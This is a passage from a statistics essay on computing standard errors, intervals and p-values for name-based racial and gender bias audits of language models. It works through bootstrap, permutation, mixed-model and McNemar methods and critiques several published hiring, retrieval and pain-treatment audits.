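√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where b and c are the counts in the last two columns and n is 24,024. For GPT-3.5-turbo this gives 0.155 points and an interval from 1.82 to 2.43, the same as the published one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gives −3.50 to −2.52. The match makes sense, because every posting appears with both races, and an unattractive match between job and applicant lowers both callback rates.

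For every posting, the audit draws names from the same fixed lists, which earlier field experiments had used. If each list had 40 names, for example, each name would appear in about 600 pairs. Resampling thousands of postings leaves the mix of names almost unchanged, so the bootstrap captures little of the variation in how well different names do. The intervals therefore describe how the gap might change with similar postings and names from the same lists, but not with other Black and White names.

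The difference could be large. In the start-up audit, about 1.3% of the variance in responses came from differences between names. If the same were true of the pair differences here, with 600 pairs per name, the design effect would be 1 + 599 × 0.013, or 8.8, and every standard error would be about three times as large. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would still be more than four standard errors from zero. But of the nine significant gaps in favour of Black names, only those of Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-5.1, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B would stay significant. There would still be evidence that newer models can favour Black names, but it would be much less certain how many do.

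The length of the lists and the 1.3% are both assumptions, but anyone with the individual answers could replace them with a calculation. They could, for example, apply Owen and Eckles's weights to the pairs, multiplying a weight for the Black name by a weight for the White name. A third weight for the posting would extend the result to other postings, but it would also increase the overcount, and postings appear to add little variation.

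### A p-value that changed with the cluster

A similar problem affected the retrieval audit mentioned earlier, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*. Its race coefficient, which compares name swaps between races with swaps within a race, had a p-value of 0.049 with clustering by name pair but below 0.001 with clustering by profession. The dataset's 30 names form 435 pairs, which, combined with 33 professions and three templates, give 43,065 tests.

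Every profession contains the same 435 pairs of names, so a race difference that the names happen to produce in one profession will tend to appear in the others. Clustering by profession mainly tests whether the difference would recur in other professions with the same 30 names. This is equivalent to resampling the postings in the hiring audit.

Clustering by pair fits the question better, but the pairs are not independent because each name appears in 29 of the 435. The audit includes a warning that its p-values may not capture this dependence. An auditor could instead draw the 30 names with replacement and keep the pairs formed by the drawn names, so that each name enters or leaves the resample together with its pairs. Because the original p-value is 0.049, even a small increase in the standard error would make the result non-significant.

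Names are not always the largest source of uncertainty, however. Another part of the same audit, with 120 name pairs and 14 templates, compared how strongly name swaps affect two types of word in the search query. Function words such as "who" and "is" responded 1.44 times as strongly as content words. The 95% interval for this ratio depended on the unit:

| Units drawn | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Combinations of name pair and profession | 1.42 to 1.47 |
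| Name pairs | 1.37 to 1.52 |
| Professions | 1.35 to 1.55 |
| Templates | 1.28 to 1.61 |

Resampling templates gave the widest interval because the ratio ranged from 0.84 to 2.07 across templates. The ratio compares two types of word within each swap, so part of a name's effect cancels, much as a template's effect cancels in a gap between groups.

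## When each group has only a few names

The name bootstrap estimated the standard error of the toy audit's gap at 2.36. This estimate is too low because each group has only three names. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for so few names, which makes the confidence interval even narrower. Both problems matter for real audits, many of which have five or ten names per group.

### Correcting the standard error and the critical value

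The bootstrap understates the variance in small samples, as noted earlier, and here the sample is the k names in a group. The variance is too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k, because those names tend to lie closer to their own average than to the long-run average of all names like them. With three names, a third of the variance is missing. Multiplying the variance by k/(k − 1) restores it, which changes the standard error to

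2.36 × √(3/2) = 2.89.

Drawing k − 1 names instead of k from each group in every resample has the same effect. The gap of 3 is now about 1.0 standard errors from zero.

The k in this formula is the number of names in one group, not in the whole audit. Hesterberg describes a survey on welfare cheating that the UK Department of Work and Pensions wanted to bootstrap. The survey had two people in each stratum (a subgroup sampled separately), so the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small, no matter how many strata there were. If an auditor resamples Black women's, Black men's, White women's and White men's names separately in Nyarko's audit, k is 10, not 20.

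The critical value of 1.96 also needs correcting, because it is right only when the standard error is known exactly. Six names give only a rough estimate. If the names' averages follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard error could easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.7 times the true one. When it is too small, a chance gap looks significant. Student's t distribution allows for this. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the six names minus the two estimated group averages. With 4 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 2.78, and the 95% interval for the toy gap runs from −5.0 to 11.0.

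The next table shows how much the two corrections matter, assuming normally distributed name averages with the same spread in both groups.

| Names per group | Bootstrap standard error as a share of the correct one | Correct critical value | False positives if the auditor corrects neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 2.78 | 18% |
| 5 | 89% | 2.31 | 12% |
| 10 | 95% | 2.10 | 8% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.02 | 6% |

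*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites similar figures from the econometric literature: false positive rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters, and a customary minimum of about 50 clusters. That minimum makes sense for uncorrected standard errors. A balanced audit with both corrections can use fewer names, but its intervals will be wider.

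### Why more repeats do not justify the t distribution

An auditor might hope that thousands of repeats per name would make the t distribution accurate even with very few names. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes a theory that seems to fit. It keeps the number of clusters, G, fixed while each cluster grows without limit, and it arrives at a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. (For the toy data that would be 5, with a critical value of 2.57. Using 4 is safer, since the comparison estimates two averages.)

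The theory requires the dependence within a cluster to fade as the cluster grows. The guide points out that this excludes even the simplest model of clustering, in which all members of a cluster share a common component. Responses about one name share whatever the model associates with that name, and this doesn't fade with repetition. Using the t distribution therefore relies on the assumption that the names' long-run averages are roughly normal. Three or five names are too few to check this, so the auditor must rely on knowledge of the names. In *What's in a Name?*, for example, Salinas and colleagues left out Denzel Washington because the model might have responded to the actor.

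### The wild cluster bootstrap

The economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed a different bootstrap for data with few clusters in 2008. It keeps every name in every resample and randomly flips the direction in which each name departs from the average. For the toy audit it works as follows:

1. Divide the observed gap by its clustered standard error, which gives 1.04.
2. Assume that the true gap is zero, so that all 24 responses have the same expected value, estimated by the overall average of 72.5. Subtract 72.5 from each response to get its residual.
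3. Toss a coin for each name. On heads, keep the name's residuals. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
4. Add the residuals back to 72.5. The result is an artificial data set with no true gap.
5. Calculate the gap in the artificial data and divide it by its own clustered standard error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. The p-value is the share of artificial ratios at least as far from zero as the real one.

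Six coins can land in 64 ways, and 24 of those outcomes give a ratio of at least 1.04 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.38. The t distribution gives 0.36.

Economists call this version "restricted" because step 2 imposes a gap of zero. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends using it routinely, because the bootstrap can work much better than the standard formulas where they fail and otherwise confirms their results.

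Other work is more cautious about small numbers of clusters. *Randomization Inference* (2024) identifies only one theoretical analysis of the method in that setting, by Canay and colleagues in 2021. They proved that it keeps false positives at the intended rate, but their proof assumes conditions that seem to require the explanatory variables to be distributed similarly in every cluster. A name audit appears to violate this requirement, because its explanatory variable, the group label, is always "Black" for some names and always "White" for others.

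Simulations also show large errors when clusters differ greatly in size. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) used 205,566 observations in 50 clusters. Cluster sizes were proportional to company incorporations in US states, which made Delaware by far the largest. Delaware always received the treatment, along with 1 to 47 other clusters chosen at random. The standard restricted version rejected a true null hypothesis too often or too rarely, in many cases by a wide margin. The unrestricted version, which skips the assumption in step 2, rejected it far too often.

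Most name audits avoid that problem by giving every name the same number of responses. Groups with unequal numbers of names are a more likely problem. If an auditor compares one name with many others, the restricted method can almost never detect a difference, because reversing the sign of that name's large residual produces an equally large gap in the other direction. The observed gap therefore never looks unusual.

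The toy results suggest that the method improves little on the t distribution in a balanced audit. It is more useful when names have somewhat different numbers of responses, or when the auditor estimates the gap with a regression that includes other variables.

### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test doesn't need a standard error. If the group makes no difference, the labels "group 1" and "group 2" are arbitrary, and any other division of the six names into two sets of three would be equally likely to produce the observed gap. The auditor calculates the gap for every possible division, always moving a name together with all its responses. The toy audit has 20:

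| Size of gap, in either direction | Number of labelings |
|---|---|
| 5.67 | 2 |
| 3.67 | 4 |
| 3.00 (observed) | 4 |
| 1.67 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.33 | 2 |

Ten of the 20 give a gap of 3 or more, so the p-value is 0.5.

The test is exact for any distribution of the names' averages, provided that names in both groups would have the same distribution if the group didn't matter. But the number of names limits how small the p-value can be. Swapping the two groups' labels gives a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value from 20 labelings is 2/20, or 0.1. No result from three names per group can be significant at the 5% level, even if the model gives every name in one group twice the salary of every name in the other.

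With four names per group, there are 70 possible labelings and the minimum p-value is 0.029. With five, there are 252 labelings and the minimum is 0.008. An auditor running 42 separate tests needs at least seven names per group to reach the threshold of 0.0012. With 20 names per group, there are about 138 billion labelings, so the auditor would try a random selection of perhaps 10,000.

With the same six names, the wild cluster bootstrap can give a p-value as low as 2/64, or 0.031. It gets this finer resolution by assuming that a name's average is as likely to fall a given distance above the overall average as the same distance below it. Six averages are too few to confirm this assumption.

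Shuffling the labels is also a good way to check a standard error. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes the equivalent in economics, called a placebo regression. Researchers add a randomly generated variable to real data and count how often its effect appears significant. When economists did this with made-up policies in US earnings data, using standard errors that didn't allow for clustering by state, they found significant effects far more than 5% of the time. In the toy audit, the gap would be significant in 10 of the 20 labelings under the naive bootstrap.

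### What the auditor shuffles

As with the bootstrap, the units that the auditor shuffles determine what the result means. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models that screened job applicants, assessed loans and prioritised patients. They used 30 first names, five for each of six groups defined by race and gender, and every applicant profile appeared once under each group. They shuffled the six group labels separately within each profile. After correction for multiple tests, four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt style were significant, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.44 to 2.67 points on a 100-point scale.

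The proof that the test is exact assumes that a score depends only on the profile, the group and random variation between calls. If a model marks down one White man's name for a reason unrelated to his group, that name lowers the group's score in every profile where it appears, and the shuffle treats each appearance as separate evidence of a group difference. The test can therefore give a significant result when only individual names matter.

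Shuffling whole names between two groups of five can separate a name effect from a group effect, although the test would probably have little chance of detecting a gap of two points. Morla and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic when they say their design, with five names per group, can't separate the two effects.

They also point out that a permutation test doesn't work with every statistic. Their main measure of disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores. Relabeling the scores doesn't change this difference, so a permutation test of it always gives a p-value of 1. They tested the range of the groups' average scores instead.

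### Mixed-effects models

Hesterberg suggests that with the very smallest samples it may be better to make additional assumptions, such as a particular family of distributions, than to bootstrap. A mixed-effects model does this. It writes each response as a sum:

y(i,j,r) = μ + β·g(i) + u(i) + v(j) + w(j)·g(i) + z(i,j) + e(i,j,r)

In this model, y(i,j,r) is the result of repeat r for name i in template j, and g(i) is 1 for names in one group and 0 for names in the other. The overall level μ and the gap β are fixed effects, single numbers the auditor wants to estimate. The rest are random effects: u for the name, v for the template, w for how the gap varies between templates, z for the particular combination of name and template, and e for the repeat. Their variances, except that of v, which cancels, are the components in the earlier formula for the variance of a gap.

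The model usually assumes that the random effects are independent of one another and that each is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. It can handle a table with many empty cells, and it estimates the gap and the variance components together. It also avoids counting the cell variation three times, as the two-way bootstrap does.

With few names, the standard error depends on how the model is fitted. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives the toy gap a standard error of 2.36, the same as the name bootstrap, because neither allows for the two group averages being estimated. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) does, and gives 2.89. The auditor still has to make sure the test uses a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, because some software compares the gap divided by its standard error with 1.96 instead.

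| Method | Standard error of the toy gap | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive bootstrap | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Name bootstrap | 2.36 | 0.23 |
| Corrected standard error, t distribution | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Mixed-effects model (REML), t distribution | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | not needed for the p-value | 0.38 |
| Permutation test | not needed | 0.50 |

In larger and less regular audits, the mixed model and the corrected name bootstrap can differ. The model's weakness is that it may estimate the variance between names as zero and then treat all responses as independent. Even with a true design effect of 3, about the value in the first year of the start-up audit, an audit with three names per group and many repeats would produce a zero estimate about one time in seven. With 20 names per group, this would almost never happen.

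A mixed model also accounts only for the sources of variation it includes. For *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses from five small open-weight models. Each model chose which of two first names best completed a sentence, such as one about a person's 45th birthday. The researchers drew the names from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and in the 2010s, and used each pair in 30 sentences. Their mixed model uses the names' gender, age, popularity and race to predict whether the language model picks the second name. It includes a term for the sentence but none for the individual name.

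The order of the names had the largest effect, with odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1 in favour of the first name. Gender had the next largest effect, and race had the smallest. Moving a White name into second place changed the log-odds of choosing it by between −0.06 and 0.19 across the five models, and the change was negative for two of them.

Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all the language models lean towards White names, but their table lists no standard errors, so readers can't tell which of the five race effects differ from zero. Any standard errors from their statistical model would also be too small if names differ for reasons other than the four attributes. Each name appears in roughly 60 responses per language model. If the intraclass correlation were 0.013, as in the start-up audit, the design effect would be about 1.8 and the standard errors should be a third larger. The design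 is well suited to accounting for differences between names, since it uses hundreds of them and the data would allow a term for each.

### Simulated intervals for clustered answers

Bowyer and colleagues, who warned against the usual formula for small tests, also simulated clustered data. They drew 100 true accuracy rates and generated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. In the clustered version, the questions came in groups of varying difficulty, much as responses in an audit are grouped by name. Neither the ordinary formula nor the clustered standard error that Miller recommends gave intervals with the right coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

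In a name audit with yes-or-no answers, that model would give each group an overall rate θ of "yes" answers and each name its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution centred on θ. A parameter d controls how tightly the names' rates cluster around θ. The auditor starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for θ and d before seeing the data, and weights those values by how well they predict the responses. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. For the gap between two groups, the auditor can do this weighting for each group and take the middle 95% of the differences in θ.

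This result is less decisive for name audits than it looks. Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that their Bayesian model used as its prior, which favours that model. When they tested other distributions, the Bayesian model's coverage generally didn't fall below that of the standard formula. They didn't test a clustered standard error with a t critical value. That method would have corrected part of the shortfall.

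Their prior also doesn't suit names. In the beta model, the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), and their prior for d implies a typical correlation of about 0.6. That may be reasonable for several questions about one difficult passage, but the start-up audit's correlation of 0.013 corresponds to a d of about 76, which the prior practically rules out. With only a few names, the prior would exaggerate the differences between them and make the interval too wide. An auditor using this approach should choose a prior that allows for small correlations and check how much the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

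### Leaving out one name at a time

A simpler and more common check is to drop each name in turn and recalculate the result. Morla and colleagues did this with their 30 first names. In hiring, dropping Allison Schroeder caused the largest change in the average spread between a profile's highest and lowest scores, 3.29 points. Elsewhere, the spread changed by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that the result doesn't depend on any single name, though they consider the hiring figure large enough to report. However, this check applies to the spread within profiles, while their four significant results concern the groups' average scores.

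Such a check can reveal that a gap depends on one unusual name, but passing it is weak evidence that the gap is real. The toy gap passes:

| Name dropped | 1a | 1b | 1c | 2a | 2b | 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The gap stays positive whichever name is dropped, yet half of all random assignments of the names to groups give a gap at least as large. Dropping one name at a time is an even easier check to pass when the lists are longer. With 20 names per group, removing a name three standard deviations from its group's average changes that average by only about 0.16 standard deviations.

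The recalculated gaps are more informative when used to calculate a jackknife standard error. Dropping each name in group 1 in turn changes the gap by 2, 0 and −2, and doing the same in group 2 changes it by −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The squared changes add up to 12.5. Multiplying by (k − 1)/k, which is 2/3 here, gives 8.33, and the square root of that is 2.89, the corrected standard error. An auditor who has already run the check can therefore calculate the standard error with no further analysis.

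Salinas and colleagues looked for outliers by plotting the average standardised response for each of their 40 names, excluding the sports questions. Black names fared systematically worse than White names, and the researchers concluded that a few outliers did not explain the gap. Those 40 averages are the data needed for a permutation test or a t test.

### One surname per group

None of these methods can correct for a feature that every name in a group shares. In the audit by Salinas and colleagues, that feature is the surname, Washington or Becker. They chose the surnames with the highest shares of Black and White bearers in US census data, and rejected others because people matched them to a race less consistently. This strengthened the racial signal but left the audit with one surname per group.

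With surnames as the unit, each group has only one (k = 1), and every method fails. The bootstrap draws the same surname every time and gives a standard error of zero. The correction factor k/(k − 1) requires division by zero, and the t distribution has no degrees of freedom. The permutation test has only two possible labelings, which give differences of equal size and opposite sign, so its p-value is always 1. A mixed model cannot separate the surname's effect from the group's.

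Resampling first names doesn't help either, because every resample still compares Washington with Becker. Washington is also the name of a president, a state and a capital city, and a language model may associate it with any of them.

Even a small surname effect could matter. If surnames of the same racial group typically shifted the salary suggested for a software developer by about $950, two of them picked at random would typically differ by $1,340, the entire observed gap. An effect of this size would be hard to notice because single answers have a standard deviation of $5,400.

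Read strictly, the audit therefore shows only that GPT-4 treated people called Washington differently from people called Becker. Comparisons between women and men of the same race don't have this problem, because both groups have the same surname.

Future audits can avoid the problem by using several surnames per group. If every first name has its own surname, the name bootstrap resamples full names and so covers both parts. If several first names share a surname, the auditor should resample surnames, each with all its first names. A permutation test then needs at least four surnames per group to reach the 5% level. Morla and colleagues could partly check for the problem because their list had more than one surname per group. When they dropped every name that shared a surname with the name people found hardest to pronounce, White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four significant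 results.

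## Measuring the gap between groups

The statistic calculated from each resample should be the gap between groups. Salinas and colleagues instead published a separate interval for each group, so readers have to compare the two by eye.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two groups can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap as a sign that they don't differ. If both averages have the same standard error, s, their intervals separate only when the averages are more than 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the gap is √(s² + s²) = 1.41s, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.77s. Gaps between 2.77s and 3.92s are therefore significant despite the overlap. Requiring the intervals to separate amounts to testing at a threshold of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

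The software-developer question could easily fall into this range. If the correlation between responses about one name were 0.10, the standard error of the $1,340 gap would be $565. The intervals for Black names (about $75,000 to $76,700) and White names (about $73,700 to $75,300) would overlap. However, the interval for the gap would run from about $200 to $2,480, which excludes zero.

Overlap between the group intervals is an even worse guide to the gap when the auditor also resamples templates. A resample with many high-salary templates raises both groups' averages, and this shared variation widens both intervals but cancels in the gap. The auditor should therefore subtract one average from the other within each resample and take the interval from those differences. Readers can't reconstruct that interval from the group intervals, which don't show how the two averages move together. Miller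 recommends publishing the difference with its own standard error, along with the correlation between the two sets of scores.

### Pairing on the template, case or seed

For two averages A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance is positive when both averages tend to be high or low together. Pairing exploits this by comparing the groups on the same template or case. In this invented example, a model scores four cases, each with the same White names and the same Black names:

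| Case | White names | Black names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| 4 | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| Average | 67 | 65 | 2 |

The variances of the two score columns are 198 and 192.7, and their covariance is 195. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of √((198 + 192.7)/4) = 9.9 points, five times the gap. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances leaves 0.67, which is also the variance of the last column. The paired standard error is √(0.67/4) = 0.41 points, so the gap is almost five standard errors from zero.

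The benefit is smaller when scores are less closely related. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's example of this case gives a reduction of only a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12.)

Pairing on cases does not remove the variation from differences between names. The standard error of 0.41 describes how the gap would vary with other cases and the same names. If each group had ten names whose long-run averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, a standard error that also allows for other names like these would be 0.98, and the gap would be only two standard errors from zero. The names themselves have no natural pairing, because Greg is no more the counterpart of Jamal than of DeShawn.

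Auditors can also give paired requests the same random seed, so that both use the same sequence of random numbers. If the prompts differ only in the name, the model will often pick the same words, and part of the random variation cancels in the gap. Sharing seeds reduces only the repeat term in the gap's variance, which is usually the smallest term in a large audit.

That benefit also varies between models. Richard Young and Alice Matthews measured it in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a November 2026 audit of how often changing the patient's race or sex changed the answer. With a shared seed, the typical rate was 0.89 times the rate with different seeds. For two models that ignored the seed, the ratio should have been 1 but was 0.93. Pairing helped most with models running on the researchers' own computer without a reasoning step. It did not help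 in 11 of the 22 seeded configurations, including every one with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Reasoning probably removes the benefit because the model writes a long text before it answers, and one different word early on can change everything after it.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and McNemar's test

When each pair consists of two yes-or-no answers, the pairs that agree contribute nothing to the gap. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that disagree. Let b be the number in which only the White name gets a yes and c the number in which only the Black name does. If the group makes no difference, each disagreeing pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

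(b − c)² / (b + c),

and it is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. With few disagreeing pairs, the auditor can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash called back only the White applicant in 926 pairs and only the Black applicant in 1,016. McNemar's statistic is 90²/1,942 = 4.17, with a p-value of 0.04. The other 22,082 pairs, in which both applicants got the same decision, don't affect the statistic. If both callback rates were around 50%, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 0.46 percentage points instead of 0.18, and the gap of 0.37 points would not be significant.

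The coin tosses must be independent, and reusing names breaks this assumption. Suppose an audit has ten pairs of names and runs each pair in hundreds of job applications. Nine pairs have 20 disagreements each, split evenly. In the tenth, all 40 disagreements favour the White name because of some quirk in how the model treats the Black name. The totals are 130 to 90, which gives a statistic of 7.3 and a p-value of 0.007, but all the evidence for a gap comes from one pair. If the ten name pairs are the units instead, the net differences are nine zeros and one 40. Their mean is 4 and its standard error is 4, so the gap is only one standard error from zero.

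An auditor can keep the advantage of pairing by summing the net differences for each pair of names and resampling the pairs. If the audit combines names freely, so that Jamal is compared with many different White names, the auditor has to resample the Black and White names separately.

McNemar's test can also fail because of how an audit defines its outcome. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs. They ranked a neutral version of the résumés and then, separately, nine versions that changed details such as gender, age or disability. They applied McNemar's test to whether candidates moved into or out of the top ten. Because the top ten always has ten places, the number of candidates who enter always equals the number who leave, and the test can never find a difference. The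 test would work if the versions competed in one ranking, or if the auditor compared scores against a fixed cut-off.

### Differences, ratios and standardized gaps

An auditor can measure a gap in callback rates as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. Rates of 50% and 48% differ by 2 points, as do rates of 3% and 1%, but the ratios are 0.96 and 0.33. The difference shows how many applicants out of 100 the gap affects. The ratio shows how much the gap reduces one group's chances, but it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the Black callback rate was 0.67 times the White rate. In the same data, the White rate of not getting a callback was 0.97 times the Black rate, which makes the gap look much smaller.

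A standardized gap is the difference between groups divided by a standard deviation, which makes outcomes in different units comparable. The auditor has to state which standard deviation was used. The $1,340 salary gap is 0.25 standard deviations of single responses, but it would be 0.67 standard deviations of the names' long-run averages if those had a standard deviation of $2,000, as in the earlier examples. The standard deviation of single responses also depends on the sampling temperature, so two audits can report different standardized gaps for the same dollar difference.

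### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, adopted with three other federal agencies. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

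The rule's legal position is now uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Auditors who cite the rule should check its current status. The rule concerns real applicants, so a name audit only borrows its threshold.

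Whatever its legal force, a ratio needs an interval, and the auditor should calculate it on the log scale. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided. Swapping the groups turns 0.67 into 1.5, whereas on the log scale it only changes the sign. If the two rates p and q vary independently, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is approximately

√((SE of p / p)² + (SE of q / q)²).

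In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, each group had 2,435 résumés. If the résumés are treated as independent, the relative standard errors are 0.062 for the White callback rate and 0.077 for the Black rate, which gives a standard error of 0.099 for the log ratio. The Black-to-White ratio is 0.67, and its logarithm is −0.40. The 95% interval for the logarithm runs from −0.60 to −0.21, which converts to ratios from 0.55 to 0.81. The callback rates clearly differ because the interval excludes 1, but it extends just above 0.80, so the data don't quite establish that the ratio is below that value.

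Low selection rates make the ratio much less stable. Yashwant and colleagues illustrate the rule with selection rates of 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. The next table shows lower rates with the same ratio, for an audit with 20 names per group and 100 responses per name. The last column assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

| Selection rates | Yes answers | 95% interval, independent responses | 95% interval, allowing for names |
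|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 600 and 400 | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| 3% and 2% | 60 and 40 | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.25 to 1.8 |
| 0.3% and 0.2% | 6 and 4 | 0.19 to 2.4 | 0.03 to 16 |

In the bottom row, one more yes for the group with four would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.83 and move it across the threshold. The formula is also unreliable with so few yes answers, and the bootstrap can fail. If the six yes answers in the other group came from only two of its 20 names, 12% of name-bootstrap resamples would contain neither name, and the ratio would require division by zero. At rates this low, the difference in percentage points is the better main result.

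Comparing every group with the highest one creates a further bias. Suppose eight groups all have a true selection rate of 10%, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The lowest estimate would typically be about 75% of the highest by chance. An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the reference group in advance.

### Combining templates with different units

Some templates in the audit by Salinas and colleagues ask for dollar amounts and others for chess predictions, so averaging over all of them requires a common scale. The auditor can create one by dividing each gap by the standard deviation of its template's responses, and should repeat that division in every resample. Before averaging, the auditor also has to reverse the sign of the gap in any template where a higher answer is worse for the person named.

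Dividing by the standard deviation gives great weight to templates with nearly constant answers. If 95% of salaries in a template are $110,000 and the rest are $108,000, the standard deviation is $436. A $108 gap in that template counts as much as the $1,340 gap in the low-context template. For outcomes in money, an auditor can instead express each gap as a percentage of the template's average, which makes the two gaps about 0.1% and 1.8%. If every answer in a template is the same, the standard deviation is zero and the standardized gap is undefined. Before seeing the results, the auditor needs a rule for these templates, such as using a fixed standard deviation from a pilot.

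### Refusals and unusable answers

Some responses contain no usable answer. A model may refuse, reply that a salary depends on experience, or run out of space before it reaches a decision. Dropping these responses is harmless only if they are unrelated to both the group and the answer the model would otherwise have given. Suppose a model decides whether to interview applicants, with 1,000 responses per group:

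| Names | Yes | No | Refused | Yes, among answers | Yes, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 450 | 50 | 52.6% | 50% |
| Black | 450 | 350 | 200 | 56.3% | 45% |

Without the refusals, the model seems to favour Black applicants by almost 4 points, but it favours White applicants by 5 points if a refusal counts as no interview.

The auditor should therefore keep every response in the data, attached to its name, and treat refusal as an outcome with its own gap and interval. For the main outcome, how to code a refusal depends on what would happen in practice. If a recruiter would reject anyone without a recommendation, a refusal counts as a no. If a person would review the case instead, the outcome is unknown, but the auditor can calculate the extremes of the possible gap. In the example, the White rate must lie between 50% and 55% and the Black rate between 45% and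 65%, so the gap could be anything from 10 points in favour of White names to 15 in favour of Black ones. The auditor can recalculate both extremes in each resample. Asking again until the model gives a usable answer has the same effect as dropping refusals, and also hides how many there were.

Invalid responses can be a minor problem when the model has to answer in a fixed format. Only 70 of the 58,080 responses in the pain audit were invalid, all from models with reasoning switched on. Most came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which used up its 6,000-token allowance before answering. To test whether failures depended on the patient's identity, Young and Matthews shuffled them among the eight identities within each combination of case and seed, so that a case that failed for every identity couldn't look like a group effect. They found no sign of dependence, but with so few failures they could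 have detected only a large imbalance.

### The pain-treatment audit

Clinicians in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities. Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. In their first study, four small open-weight models assessed six acute-pain cases, such as a broken thigh bone or a migraine. The patient was a man or a woman and White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The prompt either stated these details or signalled them only through a name, with two names per group. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The researchers ran each prompt with five seeds and compared every answer with the one for a White man on the same case and seed.

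No difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was for Google's gemma3, which rated pain slightly higher for every other group of names than for White men. For Hispanic women, the difference was 0.12 points. The interval ran from 0.05 to 0.20 when Young and Matthews resampled single pairs, and was nearly twice as wide, from 0.00 to 0.28, when they resampled the six cases.

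Each group had two names, and those for White men were Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg but only 0.01 above Todd, which suggests that the gap may be specific to Greg's name. If Greg had been the only reference name, the result would have looked like a general tendency to rate White men's pain lower. Young and Matthews did not test the difference between the two names, so it may be chance, and two names are too few to estimate how much ratings vary from name to name.

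A zero gap can also be uninformative. Meta's llama3.2 gave each case one fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was. Every paired difference was zero, so any bootstrap would give a standard error of zero. In a pilot where the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the models copied that rating every time. Neither result is evidence of how a model would treat patients if it made a real assessment.

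The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most configurations also assessed 50 cases from a clinical expert, with ten first names per group. Young and Matthews averaged the paired differences within each case and then resampled the cases 10,000 times. None of the 1,386 comparisons stayed significant after correction across the whole study, but six were significant after a weaker correction within each configuration. In all six, the prompt stated the patient's race, and the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often. The largest difference in pain ratings on the expert's cases was 0.17 points, and equivalence tests put every difference in the study within one point of zero. The opioid results were less precise, and in the first study the intervals included differences of 20 percentage points or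 more.

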